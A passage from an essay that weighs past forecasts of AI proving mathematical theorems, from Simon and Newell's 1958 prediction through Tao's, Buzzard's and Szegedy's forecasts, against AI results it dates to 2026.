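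One old objection comes from Kurt Gödel's proof in the 1930s that any reasonable system of axioms leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Freiberger and Thomas (2015) reply in *The future of proof* that this limits human mathematicians just as much as computers. A better objection is that mathematicians often can't explain how they picked a promising step, so nobody knows what to program. The optimists disagreed about how to get round this, which partly explains why their predicted dates run from 1967 to the end of this century.

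### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, that critics would find real aesthetic value in computer-written music, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Simon gave the text as a banquet speech on November 14, 1957, so the deadline was November 1967.

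Simon and Newell were extrapolating from recent successes. With a colleague, they had built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that they tried to publish a paper with the program as a co-author, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* evidently would not accept. The speech, quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), also mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and one that composed music.

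By November 1967 no computer had proved an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true 30 years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, but anyone who had given the theorem prediction a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Before the ten years were up, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered an explanation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that researchers had some early successes and believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, but then ran into much greater difficulties. The early successes meant little because the number of possible proofs multiplies with each step. With ten moves at each step, a five-step proof is one of 100,000 possibilities, which a computer can try one by one. Success at that length is almost no evidence that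 a program can find 30-step proofs.

Simon and Newell knew that a search can quickly produce too many possibilities to check. The title of their paper includes the word "heuristic", which means a rule of thumb for cutting a search down. They probably overestimated how much a few handwritten rules could do. They also had no practical way for a program to learn better rules from published mathematics, and their computers were slow and had little memory. Simon doesn't seem to have taken the slow progress as a warning, because in the 1960s he predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

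### The Robbins conjecture

The best case for saying that the theorem prediction came true before language models is a proof from 1996. It concerns Boolean algebras, which are systems that obey the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three laws are enough to produce all the others. If + means "or", the first two say that order and grouping make no difference to a sum. The third is an equation that connects + with n, which means "not". Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

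n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This equation holds in ordinary logic. n(x + y) means "neither x nor y", and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". One of the two is true exactly when x is false, so the outer "not" gives back x. The hard question was the converse, whether every system that obeys this equation and the laws of order and grouping must be a Boolean algebra.

Robbins, Huntington, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students all failed to prove that Robbins algebras are Boolean. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune 1996) describes how a computer proved it. In the early 1980s Steve Winker had proved by hand, using ideas from earlier computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory used his program EQP for the remaining step. The program started from the assumption that no such pair exists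 and searched for a contradiction, which it found on October 10, 1996, after about eight days on a single processor. A second program rebuilt the proof in full detail so that a third, very simple one could check it, much as Lean does now.

The New York Times wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it." People who followed the field were more reserved. In a mailing list post, *breakthrough in AI*, Burkhead (1996) noted that people had supplied the conjecture and that the subject lay on the fringe between mathematics and logic. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no practical ones. EQP doesn't quite reach milestone 3, which requires settling a minor open question autonomously, because it depended on Winker's reduction and on limits McCune set for the search.

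The theorem only partly fulfils the 1958 forecast. It was new and a computer proved it, but its importance is debatable, and the computer did not think of the statement itself. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, called it the closest match that came to mind but made the same reservation. A few years later, Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* surveyed the field with this forecast in mind. By then computers had discovered important conjectures and proved well-known results, but Colton found no theorem accepted by mathematicians as important that a computer had both discovered and proved.

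On a generous reading, the forecast came true in October 1996, almost 29 years late. On a normal reading, it came true in May 2026, when a model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had posed the question, but he expected the opposite answer. If the machine must also choose the question, the forecast's fulfillment could be dated to August 2026, when Claude gave up on the Riemann hypothesis and instead raised the percentage of zeros proven to satisfy it. Both 2026 dates are more than 58 years after the deadline.

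Burkhead had also warned that proving a theorem about Boolean algebra is different from proving one about complex analysis. The warning applied well to EQP, which searched through consequences of a single equation. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in complex analysis, took another 30 years and a very different kind of program.

### Zeilberger's trivial theorems

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has argued for decades that computers will make human proofs look primitive. Colton reports a version of this argument from a 2001 talk. In a 1321 treatise, Levi ben Gerson rigorously proved about 50 theorems that are now routine algebra, and he needed a page and a half for one of them, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². Computers now prove far more elaborate identities automatically. Zeilberger argued that if mathematicians regard those identities as work for a machine, they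 should welcome every computer proof, including proofs too long for a person to check. He also argued that anything a mere human can prove must be easy by comparison.

Zeilberger acted on this view, for example by writing a program to prove a theorem of John Conway's whose original proof was lost. The theorem concerns sequences such as 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, in which each term describes the previous one aloud ("one one", "two ones" and so on). Conway proved that in the long run each term of this sequence is about 1.3036 times as long as the one before. The lost proof was of a more general theorem, which covers almost any starting number. A program could handle it because most terms split into pieces that develop independently, and there are only finitely many kinds of piece to check.

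A person still had to see that the problem came down to a finite check. In that respect Zeilberger's program is more like the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, for which a computer checked about 1,500 configurations, than like the proofs of 2026. His general claim that machines would prove things beyond human reach was right, but he gave no date for it, so it could never have been proved wrong.

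Zeilberger once gave a rough date for a guess. In a 1993 essay, "Theorems for a Price", he imagined a paper from about 2100 that shows a famous conjecture to be almost certainly true and estimates that a complete proof would cost $10 billion. He expected certainty to become a luxury. So far the opposite has happened. Computers certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, while people still lacked an explanation they could follow.

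### Gowers's decades

Timothy Gowers took the search argument more literally than almost any other leading mathematician, and tried to work out how people keep the search small. In "Rough Structure and Classification" (2000), he asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, and thought computers might well have taken over the proving by then. He also anticipated a semi-intelligent database of known results. AI models were doing that job by the autumn of 2025, when they found forgotten solutions to Erdős's questions.

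These views made him some enemies. *The Politics of Timothy Gowers. 2* (2012), a hostile blog post, accused him of advocating the elimination of mathematics as a significant human activity. He had only forecast this, but the post gives an idea of how unwelcome the forecast was.

Gowers repeated the date on a panel in 2015. Freiberger and Thomas report that he saw a good chance of computers displacing human mathematicians by the end of the century. He argued that an experienced teacher can imagine writing down how a hard-working but not especially bright student would find a proof, and that programming a computer to find one is a similar task. He added that computers good enough to prove results would also become good at deciding which results to prove.

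Two years later, Gowers (2017) forecast a much earlier date. In the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, he expected computers to overtake people at finding proofs, probably "within a small number of decades". If that means two to four decades, the range is 2037 to 2057. By November 2026 AI had helped settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so his forecast was probably at least ten years too late. It was still one of the best of its time, because he named a specific ability, gave a rough date and said "probably".

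In G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* (2023), Gowers was more cautious. He said that computers might put mathematicians out of business, and that estimates of when ranged from 10 years to 200. Such a wide range is hard to prove wrong, but even its earliest date, about 2032, was too late if the forecast is judged by when computers could find proofs. Whether they will put mathematicians out of work is still unsettled.

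Gowers was less successful in predicting how it would happen. His *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?* contrasts a human-oriented approach, which tries to make a computer find proofs as a person would, with a machine-oriented approach, which relies on the computer's superior speed and memory. He thought the machine-oriented approach had reached an impasse and that progress would require a return to the human-oriented one.

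The models of 2026 don't fit either description. They learned to prove things by training on enormous amounts of human writing and then on problems that computers could mark, not from a programmed account of how mathematicians think. They look human-oriented in some ways, because a model trained on the literature tries the techniques that people would try. They also use a lot of brute effort. Claude worked through 650 failed ideas on its way to the result about zeros, and OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. Still, 650 is tiny compared with 10³⁰, and the models searched among ideas, most of which a mathematician would have recognised as ideas, whereas EQP searched among equations.

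The Jacobian counterexample is a useful test because it's a single formula that a computer might have found by chance. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an assessment that it was "highly unlikely" that Claude had found the formula by brute force. Gowers was therefore right that cutting down the search was the main problem, but he was probably wrong that people would have to understand how they do this themselves before a computer could do it.

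### One optimist out of five

Very few of Gowers's peers agreed with him in the 2010s. On November 10, 2014, five winners of the Breakthrough Prize discussed the future of mathematics on a panel at Stanford with the investor Yuri Milner. People often date the panel to 2015 because of the title of Breakthrough Prize's *2015 Math Panel with Donaldson, Kontsevich, Lurie, Tao, Taylor, Milner* (2016). Among the panelists, only Maxim Kontsevich thought human-level AI in mathematics was plausible within their lifetimes, and he doubted that building it would be a good idea.

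One reason for scepticism was that chess computers didn't seem very intelligent, since they only checked a huge number of combinations. That may be a fair description of how they played, but a program can work this way and still win, as chess computers did.

Kontsevich was 50 at the time, so "our lifetimes" meant until about the middle of the century. AI produced an Annals-level paper after eleven and a half years. He said only that it was plausible and gave little reasoning, so he judged the direction well more than he made a precise forecast. The other four were speaking off the cuff and deserve some leniency too, but they didn't see it as plausible.

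Hartnett (2026), in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, recalls that Tao imagined projects with hundreds of mathematicians, whose papers a computer would check. Authors would write in a language that software could translate into formal steps, and would get an error message wherever the check failed. The moderator and the other prizewinners found this more preposterous than Kontsevich's remark that we are probably living in a simulation. Tao gave no date, but the part about translation and error messages now fairly describes working with AI and Lean.

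Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford, predicted that a machine would produce a truly creative proof in 2021. This forecast is harder to judge because "creative" is a vaguer word. The best-known result of that year fell short of this. A DeepMind system found a pattern in data about knots, but mathematicians turned it into a conjecture and proved it. It's hard to say when a creative proof arrived. The New York Times used the word in 1996, while Feng and colleagues still withheld it in February 2026. August 2026, when James Maynard said that Claude's work on the zeros contained "a new real idea", is probably as good a date as any.

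### Szegedy's superhuman mathematician

Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher who worked at Google for many years, gave the nearest dates of anyone in this group. He forecast a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029 and later moved the date to 2026. In February 2026 he put it six months to a year away, between August 2026 and February 2027.

The last of these was a bold forecast when it was made, because AI had settled a few minor Erdős questions but no famous ones. Even in May, Nature reported that current models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, though Google was testing better models internally. Daniel Litt was puzzled that models with superhuman knowledge of the literature weren't already making big discoveries. They began making them almost immediately. The Algorithmic Bridge lists counterexamples to a 30-year-old and a 153-year-old conjecture in the last ten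 days of July alone. OpenAI announced its ten results on August 1, and *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Litt's reaction: "It's a big deal."

When Claude found the Jacobian counterexample, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called it "very exciting". Fortune (2026) presents it as a sign that language models could eventually become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had been warning about. If a superhuman mathematician is one that proves theorems no human could, this happened sooner than "eventually" suggests, and Szegedy's forecast came true well within its time frame, with Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear example because Alpöge provided guidance.

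On a broader definition, which includes building new theories that other mathematicians use, the forecast was still open in December 2026, with about two months to run. AI had yet to build such a theory. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that current models give the "how" without the "why". Claude's map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 at every point and sends three different points to a single point. Anyone can check this but would learn little from doing so.

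The earlier dates also look accurate. On the narrow definition, 2026 was correct and 2029 was about three years too late. These may be the only well-known forecasts in this group made several years ahead that came within three years of the event.

### Was Szegedy right about the method?

Szegedy based his dates on a theory of how machines would improve. The key step was autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a language that a computer can check. A system that can do this can draw statements to prove from the whole mathematical literature. The checker tests every attempt without human help. The system trains on the proofs that pass, then proves harder statements and trains on those proofs too. Because checking a proof doesn't require understanding it as a person would, nothing stops the process at human level. In a 2020 paper, which *Towards Autoformalization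 of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023) quotes, Szegedy wrote that successful autoformalization "would represent a breakthrough for general AI".

Translation took a while to work. The models tested in the 2023 paper could translate only elementary proofs in very restricted areas, and did worse on proofs that people had written naturally. In September 2025 Szegedy described the approach again in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), contrasting the error-prone reasoning of language models with formal reasoning that a computer can guarantee. That same month, Poiroux (2025) announced in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* that Szegedy's company, Math, Inc., had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size.

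Progress was then fast. Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only a paper on the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, and Scientific American reported that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. People had needed about 20 work-years to formalize the three-dimensional case, the Kepler conjecture. Szegedy was clearly right that machines could learn to formalize mathematics, though Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. cautioned that many areas still lacked the basic Lean definitions that such a translation needs.

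He was also right about the importance of automatic marking. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* attributes much of the recent progress to it, since reasoning models were trained on large numbers of mathematics problems whose solutions a computer could check. The post makes essentially the same argument as Szegedy, that human-written examples alone can't take a system past human ability because someone or something has to verify solutions that no human could have produced.

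But automatic marking doesn't require Lean. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program only has to compare two numbers. Outsiders don't know how much formal proof went into training the models of 2026, and several of the year's main results, including the unit distance proof, started as ordinary prose.

The order of events also fits the theory poorly. Szegedy expected autoformalization to lead to general AI, but the reverse seems closer to what happened. Companies built general-purpose language models, and these became good enough to formalize mathematics. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, came four months after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

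Formal proof mattered most at the end of the process. Without Lean, nobody could have trusted the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis or large parts of the Navier–Stokes work. So Szegedy was right that machines would need an automatic way to judge their work, and that people would need formal checking before they could believe superhuman mathematics. He seems to have overestimated how much of the discovery would depend on formalization. The accuracy of his dates is therefore only modest evidence for the route he proposed, since any method that improved equally fast would have met them.

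### An's prediction for the end of 2026

Chenyang An, who works on AI and mathematics, made the most testable forecast of the group. *Forward looking*, written early in 2026, predicts that by the end of that year the best AI systems will beat the median professional mathematician at both producing research-level proofs and verifying proofs. The forecast covers proofs in ordinary language, not in Lean. *Forward looking* also predicts faster progress than in 2025, partly because models had started to help train their successors.

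An also stated what would prove the forecast wrong. The systems have to outperform a randomly chosen mathematician on hard, unseen problems in several areas, given similar time. Both halves of the prediction need "robust evidence". Large numbers of AI proofs should appear in 2026, and most should survive technical review.

The first half of the prediction easily came true. In February, entrants had a week to try AI on the ten First Proof questions, which came from different fields. Quanta Magazine reported that the models solved over half, with varying levels of autonomy. Nobody gave the same questions to a random sample of mathematicians, but most mathematicians work in one or two narrow areas and would probably have solved at most one. The results from May to November removed any reasonable doubt.

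The flood also arrived, most obviously with the 722 manuscripts in October. Their quality is harder to judge because experts hadn't gone through most of them. For those with Lean code, a computer had done the checking that An wanted AI to do in prose.

Verification is a problem for this forecast. An argues that a model capable of long, difficult proofs must already have some ability to check them, since otherwise the errors would pile up. That's plausible, but a model can have some ability to check proofs and still fall far short of a professional. It can make many attempts, most of them bad, and leave someone else to select the good ones. Most of the answers to Erdős questions that Feng and colleagues graded were fundamentally flawed, even though each had passed the system's own check. Models improved a great deal after that, but a sign error still got into three papers that OpenAI chose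 to publish in October.

Nobody appears to have tested AI against a random sample of mathematicians at checking prose proofs, and under An's own rules a lack of robust evidence counts against the prediction. In early December the forecast as a whole was therefore on track to fail narrowly, even though AI may well have been better than mathematicians at this by then. An would have earned credit for the harder half of the forecast by giving each half its own probability.

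## The view that AI would first become a useful co-author

Many mathematicians who took AI seriously expected it to be a useful collaborator long before it could compete with them. Two of the most prominent were Terence Tao and Kevin Buzzard, who took up Lean in 2017 and has promoted it ever since. They thought AI would take over parts of the work while people continued to choose the questions and how to approach them.

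The argument is based on AI's uneven abilities. Language models have been trained on more mathematics than anyone alive has read and can do routine calculations without a break, but for years they also made elementary mistakes in a completely confident tone. A mathematician who knows the subject can use the strengths and catch the mistakes, so the two together should do better than either alone.

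Whether an AI's suggestions save a mathematician time depends on how long it takes to catch the mistakes. Suppose checking a suggestion takes an hour, and a good one saves five hours. If one suggestion in ten is good, checking ten takes ten hours and saves five. If four in ten are good, the same ten hours save 20. The break-even point is one in five, so a modest gain in reliability can make AI a help rather than a hindrance. Faster checking, for example with Lean, has the same effect.

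The view also relies on a weaker assumption, that the person adds something the AI lacks. If an AI can find a good approach unaided, someone who steers it may only slow it down. So even if the view is right about when AI would become useful, it could be wrong about how long AI would need a partner.

### Tao's forecast for 2026

On June 12, 2023, Tao predicted in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* that the AI of 2026 would be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research "when used properly" (Tao, 2023). He assumed that people would by then have connected the models to proof checkers, internet search and symbolic math software.

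GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, fell far short of this. Tao found that its mathematics often looked expert but was nonsense. He could usually tell a hopeless argument by its style, but with GPT-4 he had to read line by line. Still, the nonsense often mentioned relevant concepts, which an expert could sometimes rework into a correct argument. The forecast was essentially that better models and tools would do more of this reworking.

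In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao expected AI to be a "great co-pilot" within three years. A mathematician stuck on one step of a proof would hand that step to the AI. He said that AI at the time might offer ten suggestions, nine of them rubbish. The interviewer mentioned that Christian Szegedy and Tony Wu expected machines to be better than any human at finding proofs in two to three years. Tao called this timetable "maybe a little bit aggressive", but said another major breakthrough could make it possible. He said people would still be directing the work for now, but perhaps not in 50 years.

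The breakthrough may have come within months. In September 2024 Tao tried a new OpenAI model, one of the first reasoning models, on hard problems and said it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). The model's successors became good co-pilots about a year before Tao's deadline, and by the autumn of 2026 they had largely fulfilled Szegedy's and Wu's forecasts too.

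In February 2026 Tao judged that progress had come slightly ahead of schedule. But he complained in an Atlantic interview on February 24, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), that AI usually gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer. This matters for the break-even calculation because someone who knows which answers are doubtful can spend the checking time on those.

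By March he thought AI was "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because, he told a conference, it now "saves more time than it wastes". He used it to search the literature, write code, make plots and test whether an idea was worth pursuing. OpenAI reports that he considered the models useful assistants but not peers.

### Marking the forecast clause by clause

The forecast date was right. The preprint by Vakil, Bryan and Elek appeared in January 2026. A second example is the paper Tao posted on March 23 about some of Erdős's questions on interpolation, which means drawing a polynomial through given points. The website AI Beat reports that Tao was stuck on an inequality he believed but couldn't prove, that AlphaEvolve confirmed it numerically, and that ChatGPT Pro then proved it by treating it as an approximation problem.

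A standard argument of this type is meant to show that no combination of slow waves can come close to a certain function, with closeness measured by the area between the two curves. Mathematicians multiply the gap between the curves by a square wave, which jumps between +1 and −1. If the square wave is fast enough, every slow wave's contribution adds up to zero. The area can't be smaller than what remains, which depends only on the original function. ChatGPT also contributed an argument that used a theorem of Nevanlinna's that Tao hadn't known, which limits the size of a function inside a region when its size on two parts of the boundary is known.

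A person who supplied two proofs, one of them using a theorem unfamiliar to the main author, could reasonably claim to be a co-author. But Tao had divided up the problem and put the paper together, and he described the procedure as "almost mundane". AI Beat concluded that whether the AI qualified depends on what Tao had meant by co-authorship, and added that AI had not yet contributed a new insight where standard techniques fail. Less than two months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a result for which "co-author" might be too modest a word.

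"Trustworthy" is the part of Tao's forecast most open to doubt. His complaint about AI's confidence was still fair in October, when OpenAI published three papers with a sign error. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but a reader can't assume that each written step is correct. So a mathematician could trust a model combined with a proof checker, as Tao had specified, but not a model's prose alone.

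AI also became useful for checking human-written proofs. On November 20 Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, readers using several AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

The phrase "when used properly" makes the forecast hard to disprove, since anyone could blame a failure on improper use. The qualification hardly mattered in the end, because by October a single prompt was often sufficient. The last clause extended the forecast to "many other fields", and results in mathematics can't show whether that part was right.

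Tao's forecast, made three years ahead and correct to the year, is therefore one of the best on record. But it did not indicate how short the co-author stage would be. The first Annals-level paper by an AI came only about four months after Vakil's preprint. It is also unclear whether AI became a trusted collaborator first, since it had already settled Erdős problem 728 largely alone.

### Tao after the summer of 2026

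Tao's statements in the following months show that AI was quickly moving beyond the role of assistant. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), he reported on June 21 that AI was finishing almost every task in one of his Lean projects within hours. Only weeks before, skilled volunteers had taken weeks to finish the same kind of task.

In his August essay Tao mentioned a second set of ten First Proof questions, which the organisers gave to four publicly available AI systems under controlled conditions. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten, and each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing. Tao then asked readers to suppose that AI would soon do a reasonable share of research, and to consider what mathematicians would want in a world where proofs are abundant. He argued that they should give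 less credit for being first and more for explaining results and fitting them into a theory.

On September 3, Tao wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was "increasingly realistic". Until recently he had seen the problem as one of the most promising candidates for an AI-assisted success. He now feared that AI might solve it in a way that spoiled it as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced its proof five days later.

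Tao and 24 other Fields medallists then signed a declaration, which he published on September 11 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026). In it, they accept that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks. In October, Tao gave a public lecture that he had planned more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof". He explained in *Math 2.0* (Tao 2026) that recent events had changed the talk significantly. The new version covered how AI might support a community of mathematicians, rather than how it might assist with their proofs.

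In 2024, Tao's claim that people would be directing the work was partly a forecast of what machines couldn't do. By the autumn of 2026, it was mostly a claim about what people should do, which a machine can't refute by proving a theorem. Forecasts and value judgments of this kind are easy to confuse. On October 31, Tao (2026) shared a report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. The academy listed "providing key ideas" among the human tasks that will remain essential. As a forecast, this was already hard to defend, because a model had supplied the key idea in the unit distance proof.

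### Buzzard's guesses

Buzzard's early forecasts were looser than Tao's. In *Will Computers Outsmart Mathematicians?*, Buzzard (2021) described pure mathematics as a game with a finite list of rules and an infinite board, and so a natural target for AI after chess and Go. He believed that computers would start to beat undergraduates at proving theorems "within my lifetime". They did so within five years, since by January 2026 they were proving things that professionals hadn't. The forecast was right, but its time frame was loose enough to allow for a wait of 30 years.

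In *Will computers prove theorems?*, written some time after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Buzzard guessed that in the next ten years nobody would be able to type the Riemann hypothesis into a machine, press a button and get a correct proof. But he thought it "not out of the question" that in that time machines would give people mathematical ideas, understand the state of the art and help mathematicians in new ways.

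The hopeful guesses came true early, when mathematicians got ideas from AlphaEvolve in October 2025 and from Gemini a few months later. The guess about the button is harder to judge. Alpöge worked with Claude at length on the November 2026 proof, so it did not come from pressing a button. The ten years run until at least late 2032, so the guess is still open in principle, but a machine could now pass the test by repeating the public proof.

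A fairer test of Buzzard's guess would use a different problem of similar difficulty. OpenAI's October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and most of its results came from a single prompt. The guess was literally correct as of December 2026, but it probably misled readers about what was coming.

As late as May 2025, Buzzard (2025), in *Will Computers prove theorems?*, judged language models great for brainstorming big ideas but very poor on details. He wondered whether connecting them to Lean would help. It did, and within about a year the models had become strong on details. In a blog post from around the time of Xena's *Can AI do maths yet?*, he rejected reports that artificial general intelligence had arrived or would arrive the next year, calling them "nonsense".

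In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (July 2026), Buzzard explains what changed his mind. The unit distance proof relies on global class field theory, a part of number theory whose proofs take over 100 pages. In 2025, putting that theory into Lean had "seemed like a fantasy". On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided a new model, Sol, in writing a complete Lean version of the unit distance proof, including the class field theory. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about 80 times the rate of Mathlib's human contributors, who had written 2.3 million in nine years. Buzzard found some of Sol's code horrible, however.

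On July 11 a fellow mathematician sent Buzzard a counterexample that Sol had found to a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, multiplying four copies of any element together gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same kind of rule holds for group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups, and Sol's example shows that it doesn't. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation and asked for Lean code. He had it four hours later, and needed less than five minutes to convince himself that the result was right. At lunch a colleague suggested that the problem must have been easy and neglected, but Buzzard, who had once spent a week on it, thought the colleague was in denial.

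Buzzard's main project was a five-year, £1 million effort to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's model then did in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) argues that he still had work to do, because he had also promised additions to Mathlib and a document through which people could explore the modern proof. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. In November, Buzzard introduced Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), a guide to having AI verify one's papers, by remarking that in 2024 he probably wouldn't have believed 2026 would be like this.

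Few people knew more than Buzzard about how hard formalization was, but he had learned this from watching people do it, which may have misled him about the pace.

### How much people contributed in 2026

The view's central claim is that human guidance stays essential. The year's main results differ widely in how much guidance the AI had.

| Result | What people contributed | What AI contributed |
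|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | The question, the checking and a clearer write-up | The mathematics, in one attempt |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (September) | A known proof, one line stating the goal and occasional comments | 13.4 million lines of Lean |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | The question, earlier published work and perhaps more | A proof by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours |
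| The 722 manuscripts (October) | About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each | Solutions or progress on roughly 370 |
| The Riemann hypothesis (November) | Early ideas and extended guidance from an expert | Much of the argument and its technical detail |

The work on the Riemann hypothesis is the best example of collaboration. Alpöge says he had planned to work on the problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude increasingly took over from there. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

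Claude came up with the step that Alpöge singles out as most astonishing. An older method proves a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis by building a function that is zero many times over at the same points. There is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of transformations, about √X of them when the problem involves primes up to X. Alpöge also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. So he set the direction, as the collaborator view predicts, but Claude provided at least one of the key ideas, and Alpöge couldn't have checked the whole argument himself.

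At the other extreme, for the October manuscripts, people only supplied the prompt, chose the problems, most of which other mathematicians had posed, and decided what to publish. About 370 attempts worked, mostly without needing guidance during the proof. Many others failed, and an expert might have rescued some of them, but nobody knows how many.

The Fermat project needed even less judgment from people, although it translated a known proof rather than finding a new one. Anthropic reports that its staff occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the theorem.

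### The Navier–Stokes dispute

How much people contributed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. On the night of September 7, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster also published a statement making serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI, and that OpenAI announced its own result the next day. Tao wrote that the pair's arguments contained significant AI input and that outside events had forced them to release the work far earlier than planned.

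Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. According to Live Science, the company also said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. In October, Buckmaster extended the complaint to AI companies in general, writing in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026) that they compete against their own customers while holding those customers' unpublished work, private notes and grant applications.

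Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the broad method, which adds small, fast ripples to a flow again and again. The slower parts of the flow amplify each new ripple, while the ripples barely affect the slower parts, so each ripple can take over at the right moment. Their version needed a force that wasn't perfectly smooth. Tao called this one of the major promising approaches, so OpenAI's agents could have found it in the literature. The timing of the two announcements is only weak evidence of copying, because both groups were using powerful AI on the same well-known problem.

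A rumour that a method works is valuable even without details, because a team can use it to decide where to spend its computing budget. If OpenAI acted on such a rumour, people supplied an important part of the direction; otherwise, the result is close to fully autonomous. Either way, the agents worked out a very difficult proof in 88 hours, much more than Tao expected of AI when he wrote in 2024. He imagined 20 people and several AIs proving a big theorem together, and thought even that was many years away.

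### Where guidance still seemed to matter

Some mathematicians still expected people to lead. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". A post by a researcher in Madrid, *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), said that only seven weeks earlier mathematicians had been saying that AI could execute but not decide direction. As a sign that this had changed, it cited a new Fields medallist's move from academia to OpenAI. The move shows only what one mathematician expected of AI. Claude's decision that summer to switch from the Riemann hypothesis to the percentage of zeros is better evidence of what AI could do.

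The same episode is also the closest thing to a test of whether expert guidance helps. Claude tried the Riemann hypothesis mostly by itself in August and soon gave up, then succeeded in November while working with Alpöge. The comparison is rough, because the model may have improved in between and Alpöge says that results published by OpenAI also helped. It still suggests that an expert's sense of direction helped a great deal on the hardest problem AI had solved.

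Guidance may also matter more to people with less computing power. Buckmaster cites an estimate that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars, which is more than nearly all mathematicians can afford. Someone who can run only ten attempts has much more reason to choose them carefully than a company that can run 10,000 agents. But Buckmaster expects costs to fall quickly, as they did in chess, where a program on a phone now plays far better than the supercomputer that beat Kasparov.

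## The view that serious obstacles would hold until after 2030

Some mathematicians who followed AI closely expected it to stay well short of top-level research until after 2030. Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, made a careful case for this and bet money on it. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution said he was generally seen as a sceptic. He publicly revised his views several times, which makes it easier to see where the argument failed.

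### Knowing everything and proving little

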